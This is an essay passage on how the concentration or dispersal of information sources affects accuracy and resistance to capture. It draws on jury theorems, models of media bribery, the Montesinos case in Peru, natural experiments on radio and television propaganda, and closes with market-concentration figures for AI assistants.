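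Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore weaken Condorcet's condition, requiring votes to be independent only once everything that influences more than one voter is held fixed, including the evidence, the theories and the weather. With all that fixed, one adviser's mistake doesn't make another's any more or less likely. This assumption is much more plausible than full independence, but it is no longer plausible that each adviser is more likely to be right than wrong on every question, because on some questions the shared evidence is misleading.

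In their example, a government gets worse advice from a large panel of economists than from one, because the economists' errors are correlated. Half of all questions are easy, and each economist gets them right with probability 0.99. The other half are hard, and each economist gets them right with probability 0.49. One economist is therefore right 74% of the time overall. The majority of a very large panel is almost always right on the easy questions and almost always wrong on the hard ones, so it is right only about half the time.

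The example is contrived, since voters do only slightly worse than a coin toss on the hard questions. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that larger groups do become more accurate if voters are at least as likely to have any given advantage over a coin toss as a disadvantage of the same size. But their accuracy levels off at the share of questions that are easy, meaning those a voter is more likely to get right than wrong. *Jury Theorems* (2021), their entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia, puts this limit as "the group cannot beat the facts". If 80% of questions are easy and the rest are hard, no panel can be right more than 80% of the time.

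Raising that ceiling takes new evidence or better ways of interpreting it. An eleventh newspaper that rewrites the health ministry's press release adds another reading of the same document, but a reporter who counts the patients at the hospital may find something the release left out. Rival AI assistants trained on similar text could also share errors, and those errors could spread if later models train on the assistants' output. Researchers have tried to measure shared errors by comparing models' mistakes.

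### When sources listen to each other

Discussion usually helps people by giving them more evidence, but it can also end an inquiry too soon. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) gives the example of four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one that is in fact better. They put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each tries whichever treatment looks better, so only the last two test the new one. Both happen to get mildly discouraging results, which has a probability of 0.16. After all four see both results, their probabilities fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. They all now favor the old treatment, so nobody tests the new one again or learns that it is better. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her probability would have fallen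 only to 0.56, and she would have run another trial.

Zollman then simulated larger groups, running each arrangement 10,000 times. In the first, the researchers formed a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results. In the second, one researcher at the hub of the ring also exchanged results with everyone. In the third, everyone saw everything. The ring found the better treatment most often and the fully connected group least often, though the fully connected group was by far the fastest. Replacing the hub with equal access for everyone made the group less reliable because any researcher's unlucky results now reached everyone at once.

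The effect is fragile, so it is a weak argument for keeping people ignorant of each other's work. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model with other settings. In Zollman's version, the new treatment works 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage vanished once the new treatment worked at least 52.5% of the time. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group found the better treatment in 99.12% of runs and the ring in all of them. The ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the connected group.

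The best-known historical example has also been challenged. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, using a method unsuited to detecting the relevant kind. Zollman and others argued that the wide circulation of this result led doctors to neglect, for three decades, the bacterium that causes most stomach ulcers. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the English-language research from the decade before Palmer's study and found that scientists had already largely abandoned the bacterial theory.

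A more modest point still holds, which is that a community needs some people to keep testing an unpopular idea for a while. Isolating people from one another can achieve this, but it has large drawbacks. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest relying on stubborn researchers, or demanding more data before anyone accepts or rejects a theory, so that people can disagree and still see all the results. They also cite work by Holman and Bruner in which some participants are biased and try to sway the rest. Better-connected groups did better in that work, so isolation does little to protect people from someone who wants to mislead them.

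### One good source against eleven weak ones

If accuracy is all that matters, the case for a single good source is strong. A source that is right 90% of the time beats a majority vote of eleven independent sources that are each right 60% of the time, because the majority is right only 75% of the time. Matching the good source would take about forty of the weak ones. If the weak sources all repeat a single agency that is also right 60% of the time, and do so on more than a quarter of questions, no number of them will match the good source.

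Adding the weak sources to the good one can make a reader less accurate. If ten sources at 0.6 join the one at 0.9 and she follows the majority, her accuracy drops to about 0.81. If she knew how accurate each source was, she could side with the good one unless at least eight of the other ten contradicted it, but this would raise her accuracy above 0.9 by less than one percentage point. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call such differences in competence the main threat to the claim that larger groups do better.

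Defenders of dispersed sources can reply that when everyone shares an error, nobody is in a position to notice it. The good source is wrong on one question in ten, and so is everyone who relies on it. A majority of the eleven weak sources is wrong more often, on about one question in four, but all eleven are wrong on only about one question in 24,000, so somebody nearly always has the right answer and can argue for it. People also usually need other sources to find out that the good one is right nine times in ten, and that average doesn't show which questions it gets wrong. A state broadcaster could be right nine times in ten and still mislead its audience about everything that embarrasses the government.

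The reply depends on people's ability to recognize the dissenter who is right. On more than 99% of questions, at least one of the eleven weak sources disagrees with the others, so a reader learns very little from disagreement alone. Someone has to be able to check who is right and have a reason to do it. A correction is also little use if it comes too late, as when people in the path of a flood learn a month afterwards that one forecaster in eleven was right. Some mistakes become obvious without a dissenter. If the only weather service forecasts a dry day and it rains, everyone finds out. A single source can also invite correction. If a national statistics office publishes its raw data and methods, thousands of outsiders can look for its mistakes, although nobody else collects the data.

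## Why many independent outlets are harder to buy or silence

Eleven newspapers that rely on the same evidence can't do much to correct one another's mistakes. They can still be useful against a government that wants to hide something, because it has to keep all eleven quiet. Besley and Prat (2006) worked out what that would cost in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*. They study capture, which means bringing a source under the influence of a government or other interest by payment, threat or purchase. Every outlet in their basic model has the same information, so the only benefit of having more outlets is that they are harder to silence.

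### Paying each outlet as if it were the only one

In the model, a politician in office is either good or bad, and voters can't tell which before the next election. If she is bad, the outlets may get proof of it. She then privately offers each outlet money to suppress the proof. Each outlet either accepts or publishes, and the voters decide whether to keep her. Outlets cannot invent stories, and a story in any one of them reaches every voter.

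The outlets that publish share the audience equally. Three quantities, besides the number of outlets n, determine what happens:

- a is the revenue that the whole audience is worth.
- r is the value to the politician of staying in office.
- τ (tau) is the transaction cost, or how much she must spend to give an outlet a benefit worth 1.

Suppose that a is 10, τ is 1.5, r is 100 and there are six outlets. If all six published, each would earn about 1.67, so it might seem that a benefit of 1.67 would keep each of them quiet. But an outlet that expects the other five to stay silent could publish alone and win the whole audience, worth 10. The politician therefore has to give every outlet 10, which costs her 15 each time, or 90 in total. That is less than 100, so she buys all six. A seventh outlet would raise the bill to 105, which is more than the office is worth to her. Buying six of the seven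 would achieve nothing, because the last one would tell everybody, so she buys none. In general, capture pays only if

n × τ × a ≤ r

If one company owned all seven outlets, it would compare her offer with the 10 it could earn by publishing, so she could silence all seven for 15. A merger can therefore make capture much cheaper even if no newspaper closes.

Ownership also affects τ. Until 2003 the car maker FIAT controlled two of Italy's three leading national newspapers, and a government could reward it by restricting car imports or subsidizing car purchases. Besley and Prat expect outlets with such owners to be easier to influence than independent ones. The same reasoning would apply to an AI company that wants government contracts. If τ were 3 instead of 1.5, each outlet would cost 30, and four outlets would be enough to keep the press free.

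Voters in the model understand that the politician may have bought the outlets' silence. But a captured press is silent about good and bad politicians alike, so voters can't tell from its silence whether she is good, and they re-elect her. Suppose half of all politicians are good and the outlets get proof against 60% of the bad ones. Then 30% of incumbents lose office if the press is free, and none do if it is captured.

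Besley and Prat compared 88 countries. Where the top five newspapers had more than three-quarters of the market, the head of government had been in office for 10.8 years on average, against 5.3 years elsewhere. They call this evidence crude and don't claim it shows cause and effect. Long-serving rulers may also be the ones who concentrate the press.

In another version of the model, anyone can start an outlet by paying a fixed cost. Lowering that cost brings in more outlets and makes capture harder. But a captured press can have more outlets than its readers alone would support, because the prospect of bribes attracts founders. A large number of newspapers is therefore weak evidence that they are free.

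### What Montesinos paid in Peru

In the 1990s Peru had elections, opposition parties, courts and a constitution that protected the press, but Vladimiro Montesinos, President Alberto Fujimori's intelligence chief, controlled much of the state through bribery. He made the people he bribed sign receipts and contracts, and filmed them taking the money so that he could expose anyone who turned against him. In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido (2004) used these records to compare the bribes he paid between 1998 and 2000, when he was trying to secure a third term for Fujimori.

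| Recipients | Typical monthly bribe | Total per month | How many he needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000, a rough estimate for all judges | Three of the five Supreme Court judges; in lower courts, a friendly judge to assign to sensitive cases |
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 | Ten more votes in Congress |
| Large television channels | $500,000 or more | Over $3 million | Every widely watched channel |

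The most popular channel, Channel 4, received $1.5 million a month. Channel 2 received $500,000 under a contract that let Montesinos review each day's news before broadcast and veto any journalist. It also needed his written approval to interview a candidate. Channel 9 took $50,000 to fire two journalists, and a tabloid newspaper charged $3,000 to $4,000 for a front-page headline. Montesinos could afford these payments because, according to his bookkeeper, he was taking in $8 million to $9 million a month by 2000.

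McMillan and Zoido attribute the larger bribes paid to television owners more to bargaining power than to wealth. The owners were richer than judges, and a few thousand dollars might not have tempted them, but many were heavily in debt. Fujimori's party had 51 of the 120 seats in Congress, so Montesinos needed ten defectors for a majority. He bought twelve, which meant no single defector could hold out for more. A large television channel could hold out, because it could expose him even if he had bought all the others. Television viewers also know that millions of other people have seen the same thing. That matters to someone deciding whether to join a protest, because protesting is dangerous for a few people but much safer for a crowd.

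Montesinos also used force. In 1997 Channel 2 reported that his agency had tortured its own agents and his income was far larger than his salary. The channel's majority owner, Baruch Ivcher, later said he had turned down a $19 million bribe. The government stripped Ivcher, a naturalized immigrant, of his citizenship. Because foreigners could not own television channels, a compliant judge gave control to minority shareholders who supported Montesinos. This led to protests in Lima and condemnation from the US House of Representatives, but Channel 2 became a propaganda outlet. The price in Besley and Prat's model protects the press only from a government that has to pay it. A government willing to accept the consequences of confiscating an outlet can avoid paying, much as Russia's did when it brought the NTV channel under control in 2001.

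Montesinos did not buy Channel N, a cable channel with only tens of thousands of subscribers. It belonged to *El Comercio*, a financially sound newspaper that one family had controlled for a century. In a recorded conversation he dismissed the newspaper because it printed only 80,000 copies, while Channel 4 reached two million people. McMillan and Zoido suggest that he may also have been unable to buy the owners, who valued their reputation.

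On September 14, 2000, two opposition congressmen released a tape of Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change sides. The bookkeeper had taken the tape from Montesinos's office. One of the two congressmen who released it, Luis Iberico, was a journalist whom Channel 9 had taken money to fire. Channel N showed the tape repeatedly, and activists put up large screens in the streets for people without cable. The bribed channels then broadcast it as well, although Montesinos had warned their owners that if he fell, they would too. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

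The case supports the model's explanation of why television was so expensive, but it doesn't fit the claim that buying all the outlets but one is pointless. Montesinos left one channel and several newspapers free, and Fujimori still got his third term. Those newspapers had already accused the government of corruption, and Montesinos had answered with denials and counter-accusations. A film of the bribe was much harder to deny. It also came after two years of slow economic growth and an election widely thought to be rigged. Also in 2000, an opposition politician in Ukraine released recordings of President Leonid Kuchma ordering officials to harass his opponents. Thousands protested, but Kuchma stayed in power.

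### Finding the story and being believed

Channel N got the Kouri tape from a disloyal bookkeeper rather than through its own reporting, and few outlets can count on such a source. Besley and Prat consider a version of their model in which each outlet chooses how much to spend on investigation. The politician then has to pay only the outlets that have the story. If three of the seven outlets in the example have it, silencing them costs 45 instead of 105. An outlet with no reporters able to uncover wrongdoing does not raise the amount the politician has to pay.

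A government can also interfere with an investigation before there is a story to suppress. *Silence the Media or the Story?* (Louis-Sidois and Mougin, 2020) distinguishes this from paying to stop publication. If the interference prevents anyone from gathering the evidence, rival outlets cannot publish it.

Some outlets stay silent without being paid. *Reputation and news suppression in the media industry* (Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez, 2018) models outlets that want to be known for quality and worry about being proved wrong. In the model, a monopoly suppresses scoops even when its evidence is strong. Competing outlets publish well-supported scoops but hold back weaker evidence that would still have been useful to readers. Competition therefore helps, though early signs of wrongdoing may still go unreported.

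An outlet that exposes corruption also needs readers to believe it. Montesinos's tabloids ran hundreds of stories smearing the journalists who investigated the government, and called one of them an undercover terrorist. Such attacks can lower the bribes needed to capture an outlet. Vaidya and Gupta (2016), in *Corruption via media capture*, compare one outlet with two. A second outlet means another bribe to pay, but each outlet may also find it harder to expose corruption alone while its rival cooperates with the government. When the second effect is stronger, the government can capture two outlets with lower bribes than it would need for one.

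When outlets can make false allegations as well as true ones, competition between them does not always deter corruption better than a monopoly would, according to the model in *The nature of corruption deterrence in a competitive media sector*. In *Competitive capture of public opinion*, opposing interests each try to slant the news, and their efforts do not cancel out. Citizens know that both sides are doing this, so they discount the most informative reports, including true ones.

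### When more competition makes capture cheaper

*The Price of Silence* (Trombetta and Rossignoli, 2020) drops the assumption that one outlet can inform everybody. In its model, a share α of voters look for political news and will find a scandal wherever it appears. The rest choose one outlet for sport or gossip, and learn about the scandal only if that outlet reports it. If α is less than half, a politician who needs half the votes can let some outlets publish. The share of outlets she must silence is 1/(2(1 − α)), which is five-sixths if 40% of voters look for political news.

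They also change how outlets earn money. An outlet's revenue is its share of readers raised to the power δ. If δ is 1, twice as many readers bring in twice the revenue, as in Besley and Prat's model. If δ is 2, they bring in four times as much. Revenue can rise faster than readership, for example, when outlets sell their advertising space to a single dominant buyer. Silent outlets keep their sport and gossip readers, so the politician has to pay each one only the extra revenue it would earn by publishing. If she leaves m of the n outlets free, that payment is

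(α/(m + 1) + (1 − α)/n)^δ − ((1 − α)/n)^δ

With α at 0.4, δ at 2 and an office worth 1, the formula gives these results:

| Outlets | Outlets she must silence | Payment to each | Total cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | Captured |
| 3 | 3 | 0.32 | 0.96 | Captured |
| 4 | 4 | 0.28 | 1.12 | Free |
| 5 | 5 | 0.26 | 1.28 | Free |
| 6 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.40 | Captured |
| 12 | 10 | 0.03 | 0.31 | Captured |

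With up to five outlets, someone buying the outlets' silence has to pay all of them, and the total cost rises with their number, as it does in Besley and Prat's model. With six, she can leave one free. An outlet that refused her money would then have to share the politically interested readers with the free one, so refusing is worth much less and each outlet becomes far cheaper to silence. As the number of outlets grows, the total cost eventually falls towards zero.

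The cost falls to zero only if both assumptions change. If most voters look for political news, a single free outlet can still ruin her plan. If revenue is proportional to readership, the total cost approaches 2 in this example. That is still less protection than in Besley and Prat's model, where each additional outlet adds the same amount to the total cost.

Much therefore depends on whether a story spreads beyond the outlet that breaks it. Trombetta and Rossignoli doubt that captured outlets will repeat it, since the government is paying them not to. Montesinos evidently thought the same when he ignored Channel N. He was right for a while, but the channels he had bribed repeated the story once enough people had seen the tape.

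The evidence that competition weakens outlets is better than the evidence that it leads to capture. Trombetta and Rossignoli cite Julia Cagé's study of French local newspapers, which found that a new competitor reduced existing papers' circulation by nearly 20% and their share of hard news by 9% to 13%. They also point to Bulgaria, where most traditional outlets lose money and public institutions are the largest advertisers. Another study found that incumbents in Italian towns were more likely to win re-election after a new newspaper opened. Trombetta and Rossignoli note that this fits their model, but the study also found that the towns' governments became more efficient, which suggests that some mayors had earned their re-election. Besley and Prat also show that an active press can reduce turnover by making politicians behave better.

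Governments can exploit outlets' financial weakness without bribing each one. *The Architecture of Media Capture* (2026) describes governments in Hungary, Turkey and Egypt that combine financial pressure, regulation and control of ownership. A government that withdraws its advertising from a struggling newspaper can make it cheap for a friendly businessman to buy. Opening another small newspaper would do little to prevent this. An established outlet that can support itself on income from its readers is harder to take over, and *El Comercio*'s finances helped it keep Channel N independent.

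## Evidence from radio, television and censored internet access

Montesinos paid Peru's television owners millions of dollars because he thought their channels could sway an election. Comparing viewers with non-viewers is a poor way to check whether he was right, because people who listen to a party's speeches every evening probably supported it already. Researchers instead look for cases where people's own preferences didn't determine which sources they could receive. A hill may block a station's signal in one village but not the next, or an experimenter may randomly choose who gets uncensored internet access. If the two groups are otherwise alike, any later difference in their votes or beliefs is probably due to the source.

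### German radio before and after January 1933

Within a few weeks in early 1933, German radio went from favouring the Nazis' opponents to favouring the Nazis, while its transmitters and listeners stayed the same. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) used this switch to separate the effect of what was broadcast from the effect of having radio at all. The state postal company and private investors had set up nine regional broadcasters in 1923 and 1924, which for some years offered concerts, plays and lectures but hardly any politics. In 1929 nationalists organized a referendum on renouncing the Treaty of Versailles. The government responded by adding political news that favoured its own side, and it kept Nazis and Communists off the air. Hitler became chancellor and gained control of the radio on January 30, 1933, five weeks before the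 next election.

The researchers estimated signal strength in each locality from the position and power of the transmitters and the terrain in between. They compared how the Nazi vote changed in places with good and bad reception. Looking at changes removes the effect of any lasting difference between the places, such as one being mostly Catholic. They also estimated what the national result would have been without radio.

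| Election | Politics on the radio | Nazi vote | Estimated Nazi vote without radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | Pro-government, Nazis excluded | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| March 1933 | Pro-Nazi | 43.9% | 41.0% |

In 1930 radio reduced the Nazis' vote share by about four percentage points. Without it they would have come close to the Social Democrats, the largest party, who won 24.5%. In 1933 five weeks of radio propaganda raised the Nazis' share by about three points, roughly a quarter of their total gain since the previous November. That is a large effect for such a short time, especially as the broadcasts were aimed mainly at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio.

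Other results fit the same pattern. Pro-government radio reduced support for the 1929 referendum and helped the sitting president, Paul von Hindenburg, against Hitler in 1932. Radio had no measurable effect on Nazi party membership until 1933, when it began to increase membership. Places with good reception had not voted differently from other places before radio carried political news.

The 1933 estimate is the less reliable of the two, because by then the government was arresting Communist leaders and Nazi gangs were attacking Social Democrats' meetings. The arrests and attacks would distort the comparison if they were worse in towns with good radio reception, but not if they were equally common in places with and without radio.

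The Nazis became the largest party in July 1932, with 37.3% of the vote, while radio was working against them. This makes it hard to believe the claim Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, made in August 1933 that they could not have taken power without radio. Some historians think that propaganda added little to the other causes of their rise. The estimates support a position between these views, since three or four percentage points can matter a lot in a close contest but are too few to explain the Nazis' growth from 2.6% of the vote to over 40% in five years.

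The 1930 result is evidence that concentrated control is not always bad for freedom. A government that dominated radio used it to keep an anti-democratic party off the air, and this worked. But the Nazis inherited the same power over radio when they took office in 1933, whereas they had to ban or take over Germany's newspapers one at a time. They called their takeover of German institutions *Gleichschaltung*, usually translated as "coordination". Little of this remained to be done in broadcasting, because Franz von Papen's government had forced out the private shareholders and put the regional companies under state control the year before. Goebbels's new ministry took charge of the national broadcasting company, dismissed many of its staff, and turned the regional companies into branches of a single service. It also promoted a cheap receiver so that more people would listen.

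Adena and colleagues also studied the years after 1933, when Germany came close to having the single controller that Hayek feared. They measured support for the regime's persecution of Jews mainly by the number of anti-Semitic letters that people in each place sent to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* and the number of Jews deported before 1942. They treat deportations as a sign of how often ordinary Germans denounced their neighbours, but this measure is imperfect because officials also decided whom to deport.

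On average, radio increased both the letters and the deportations. The effect was strongest in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, which the researchers identified partly by whether the inhabitants had attacked Jews during the Black Death of 1348 to 1350. In places with a sizable Jewish community and no such history, radio reduced both. If the broadcasts had only told people that they could attack Jews without punishment, they should not have reduced persecution anywhere. Some listeners must have changed their minds, and some of those turned against the message. Hayek wrote that a single controller could mould people's minds in any direction it chose. This evidence suggests that he overstated its power, although the broadcasts still made persecution worse in the places most inclined to it.

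### NTV and Sinclair

Russia's parliamentary election of December 1999 offers a test of what one independent source can do when the government controls or influences the others. NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government. About three-quarters of the population could receive it, and who could receive it depended largely on where the Soviet Union had built transmitters for an educational channel. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) compared places that could receive NTV with otherwise similar places that could not.

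Access to NTV lowered the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points and raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points. It also reduced turnout by 3.8 points, so the channel seems to have discouraged some people from voting. In surveys of individual voters, people who watched NTV were more likely to vote for the opposition, even after the researchers accounted for how they had intended to vote a month earlier.

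These effects are very large, given that the government party, Unity, won only about 23% of the vote nationally. But Unity was a few months old and had almost no record, so voters had little to judge it by except what they saw on television. A channel would probably have less influence over people who had supported the same party for thirty years.

NTV was independent of the government but not impartial. Its owner, the businessman Vladimir Gusinsky, had used it to support President Boris Yeltsin in the 1996 election and was now favouring Yeltsin's opponents. The state channels meanwhile promoted Unity and attacked its rivals. Viewers who received NTV therefore heard two slanted accounts, where other viewers heard mostly one. This situation fits Justice Black's phrase "antagonistic sources" better than it fits the idea of neutral reporting.

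The channel soon lost its independence. In June 2000 prosecutors jailed Gusinsky for three days. In return for the authorities dropping the charges against him, he then agreed to sell his media company to Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company, to which it owed a great deal of money. He left the country and disowned the deal, but Gazprom took over NTV in April 2001. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled that the state had used his detention to put pressure on him. Many of NTV's journalists moved to a smaller channel, TV-6, which went off the air in January 2002 after a court ordered the company behind it to close. NTV had been influential because it was the only independent national channel, but this also meant that the government had only one such channel to take over.

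Control can also change hands through an ordinary sale. Sinclair, which in 2004 planned to show a documentary attacking John Kerry on all its stations, bought fourteen more American stations from the Bonten Media Group in September 2017. Ten of them produced local news. Martin and McCrain, in *Yes, Sinclair Broadcast Group does cut local news, increase national news*, collected transcripts from 743 stations for the second half of 2017 and compared the stations Sinclair had bought with others in the same towns before and after the sale. Stations in the same town cover the same events for the same public, so a busy month in Washington should affect them all.

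A computer program sorted more than seven million short segments by topic. After Sinclair bought the stations, the share of their airtime spent on national politics rose by about three percentage points, or a quarter of the average level. Their coverage of local politics fell by roughly a tenth. To measure political slant, the researchers checked how often each station used phrases typical of Republican or Democratic members of Congress. The Sinclair stations moved to the right by about one standard deviation, a typical distance between an American station and the average one.

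If the new owner had made the change only to suit local taste, ratings should have risen. They appear instead to have fallen slightly, though by too little to rule out chance. Stations that Sinclair had owned for longer drew audiences about one percentage point smaller than their rivals'. The company could accept a small loss of viewers because it could produce a political segment in one studio and show it on nearly two hundred stations, whereas a report on a town council is useful in only one town. The change therefore had a commercial motive as well as a political one, and even an owner with no political views might have cut local coverage to save money.

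Most viewers stayed in the first months rather than switch to a rival station in the same town, perhaps because they watched mainly for the weather, crime and sport, which changed much less. The study does not show whether the new coverage changed anyone's vote. Large owners do not all have the same effect, since some other groups that bought local stations changed the amount of local news in different directions.

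### A private station in the Rwandan genocide

Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda organized the killing of at least half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) urged its listeners to take part. The station had been on the air for less than a year, and its music and informal talk had made it popular. RTLM was a private company, so its history suggests that breaking a state broadcaster's monopoly does not always make a country safer.

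One of RTLM's founders, the historian Ferdinand Nahimana, had run the state information office responsible for Radio Rwanda. He lost that post in 1992, after the station broadcast a false report that helped provoke a massacre of Tutsi in Bugesera. Opposition parties had just entered the government, and Radio Rwanda became more moderate. Nahimana and other hardliners close to the president got around that restraint by starting a private station.

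Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how much the station added to the killing. Rwanda is so hilly that a ridge could block a village's signal for reasons unrelated to the village's politics. He compared villages with good and poor reception, using the number of people later prosecuted for genocide crimes to measure participation. He attributed about 51,000 perpetrators to the broadcasts, or roughly a tenth of the overall violence.

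The broadcasts increased killing by both organized militias and ordinary civilians. Militia violence also rose in villages near those with good reception, even where people could not hear the station. These indirect effects were larger than the direct ones, perhaps because militias recruited and travelled across village boundaries. The number of listeners is therefore a poor guide to a station's influence.

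Critics have questioned how much the comparison can establish. A map of reception does not show who owned a radio or listened to RTLM, and researchers who do not know a population's habits may misread it. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* sets Yanagizawa-Drott's argument beside a broader one from the political scientist Scott Straus, who holds that RTLM's messages mattered only because of the wider violence around the people who heard them. Both can be right, because the estimate concerns what the broadcasts added in a country already in civil war, where soldiers, officials and militias were directing the killing. It is not evidence that the same words would have led to massacres in peacetime, and it implies that about nine-tenths of the violence had other causes.

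The most important facts about RTLM were who ran it and what they wanted. Defenders of dispersed sources could fairly reply that in 1994 it was hardly a rival to the people in power, since its owners were allied with many of those who carried out the genocide. But in 1993 it was a separately controlled station that aired what the state broadcaster no longer would, and anyone who counted only owners would have considered its arrival progress.

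### What people do with access

Most East Germans could receive West German television, which their government did not control, because the signals crossed the border. Western observers commonly assumed that this would undermine the communist regime. Hayek's third premise requires that people lack outside sources of this kind, so it did not hold for most East Germans.

The West German television signal was too weak to reach most of the area around Dresden, in the south-east, which other East Germans called the "Valley of the Clueless". Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, compared young people there with those elsewhere in East Germany, using surveys from the late 1980s that the regime had kept secret. Their method allows for people who could receive the signal but did not watch. Suppose 90% of people watch in one region and 10% in Dresden, and satisfaction with the regime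 is 8 percentage points higher in the first region. The share who watch differs by 80 points, so the effect of watching on people who watch only if they have reception is 8 divided by 0.8, or 10 points.

Watching West German television made East Germans more satisfied with life in East Germany and more supportive of its regime. Kern and Hainmueller's explanation is that people mostly watched entertainment, which made evenings under a dull and restrictive government more bearable. Consistent with this, applications for permission to leave the country were more common where people could not receive the western channels.

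The argument depends on Dresden being much like the rest of the country apart from its poor reception. If its people had worse housing or dirtier air, they might have been less content for those reasons. Some respondents may also have hidden their real opinions from an official institute, though this would distort the comparison only if they did so more in one region than in the other.

In *How did West German TV affect East German protests?*, Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern found no evidence that western television had helped to bring people onto the streets in 1989, even though the fall of East Germany's government within about a year of the last surveys might suggest that it mattered. They warn against broad claims that the media bring about protest or democracy, but also say there is too little evidence to rule such effects out.

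An experiment in Beijing most clearly separates having access from using it. China's censors block many foreign websites, and the software needed to read them usually costs money. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, worked with about 1,800 university students from 2015 to 2017. They gave some students, chosen at random, the software free for 18 months and left the others with the ordinary censored internet. For four months, they also encouraged some of those with the software to visit blocked Western news sites, partly by offering rewards for answering questions about the news there. They could see which foreign sites the students with the software visited.

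Free access on its own changed very little. Nearly half of the students who received only the software never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked news. Students who also received encouragement, including rewards, began to read foreign news and kept reading it after the rewards stopped. Their earlier lack of interest was therefore not a settled preference. Many seem not to have known what the blocked sites contained or why they might want to read them, and this ignorance is probably one of the more useful effects of censorship for a government.

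Reading the news made these students more knowledgeable about current events, more pessimistic about China's economy, more sceptical of its government and more likely to plan to leave the country. According to a note on the study by Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship, access with encouragement moved the middle student from the 47th percentile to the 56th across all the outcomes. That is a moderate shift for an individual, but a large one for a programme that asked students to do little more than read a newspaper.

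Chen and Yang found that students told others some of the news they learned, but the effect was small. The researchers put both findings into a simple model of how information spreads. If few people look for blocked news and each of them informs few others, most people will never hear it, so censorship can work even in a country where many people have the means to get around it. Hayek thought that intellectual freedom was effective as long as somebody could argue for any idea, but in this case somebody could, and hardly anyone else heard about it. Yang told the American Economic Association that people who want to weaken censorship have to think about demand for information as well as its supply.

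The students were young, educated and living in the capital, so they were not typical of China. Less educated people might have been less interested or more easily persuaded. The researchers also chose which sites to recommend. The experiment shows that regularly reading Western news changes what Chinese students believe, but students who looked for foreign sources on their own might have read different sites and come to quite different beliefs.

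### From one region to a whole country

Comparisons between places can miss effects that a source has on everyone. If a minister resigns because NTV has exposed him, voters in towns without NTV benefit as much as voters in towns with it, so the comparison shows no difference. The same is true if a government behaves better because it knows an independent channel is watching. Since outside scrutiny is one of the main things people want from independent media, such estimates may leave out much of the value of these media. They can also overstate a channel's effect. If state channels respond to NTV by attacking the opposition more fiercely, the whole country sees the attacks, and the comparison will make NTV look more helpful to the opposition than it was.

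Elections raise a further difficulty because each happens only once. The German estimates come from an economic depression, and the Russian ones from a contest between parties that voters barely knew. NTV reduced Unity's vote by 8.9 points, but that figure can't be applied to a channel in Brazil, or even to the next Russian election. The direction of an effect is a little safer to generalize than its size, since in both Germany and Russia broadcasts won votes for the side that controlled them. But the East German case suggests that even the direction may not hold elsewhere.

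The NTV study compares similar places with and without one independent channel, but Russians who could not receive NTV still had newspapers that the government did not own, so they were not under a single controller. Germany after 1933 came much closer to single control, but the Nazis silenced rival sources at the same time as they introduced terror, so nobody can separate their effects. Hayek's claim that propaganda under a single controller differs in kind from competing propaganda therefore remains largely untested.

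These methods also detect power only when someone uses it. If Sinclair had bought the fourteen stations and left their news alone, Martin and McCrain would have found no effect, although the company could still have changed the coverage the following week. People who think of liberty as non-interference would have had little to complain about, but for a republican such as Pettit, the viewers would have been under Sinclair's power from the day of the sale.

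## How concentrated AI assistants are

Viewers who disliked what Sinclair did to their local news could switch to another station in the same town. Users of AI assistants can switch too, but the rival assistants may depend on the same models or publishers. It therefore helps to measure concentration separately for assistants, models and publishers.

### Who uses which assistant

The research firm Sensor Tower estimates that OpenAI's ChatGPT had 46.4% of the worldwide audience for AI assistants in May 2026, ahead of Google's Gemini with 27.7% and Anthropic's Claude with 10.3% (Business Standard, *ChatGPT market share slips below 50% as Gemini, Claude gain ground*). ChatGPT's lead is larger in website visits. The measurement firm Similarweb gave it 55.7% of visits to generative AI sites in October, against 24.2% for Gemini and 11.5% for Claude (林, 2026, *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半*). The visit counts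 leave out phone apps, so they miss much of Gemini's use on Android phones.

Competition regulators measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each company's market share, in percent, and adding up the squares. The result, called the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, is 10,000 for a monopoly and 5,000 for two equal rivals. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equally large companies that would make a market just as concentrated. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) calculates the index for news websites in 77 countries, grouping sites by owner. The last row of the table uses the 42 countries with the most reliable data.

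| Market | Largest share | Index | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, October 2026 | 91% | About 8,300 | 1.2 |
| Visits to generative AI sites, October 2026 | 56% | About 3,800 | 2.6 |
| Audience of AI assistants, May 2026 | 46% | About 3,100 | 3.3 |
| Visits to news sites, median country | 29% | 1,715 | 5.8 |

Assistants are much less concentrated than web search, but more concentrated than news sites in a typical country. The comparison is rough, because the first three rows are international and the last is national.

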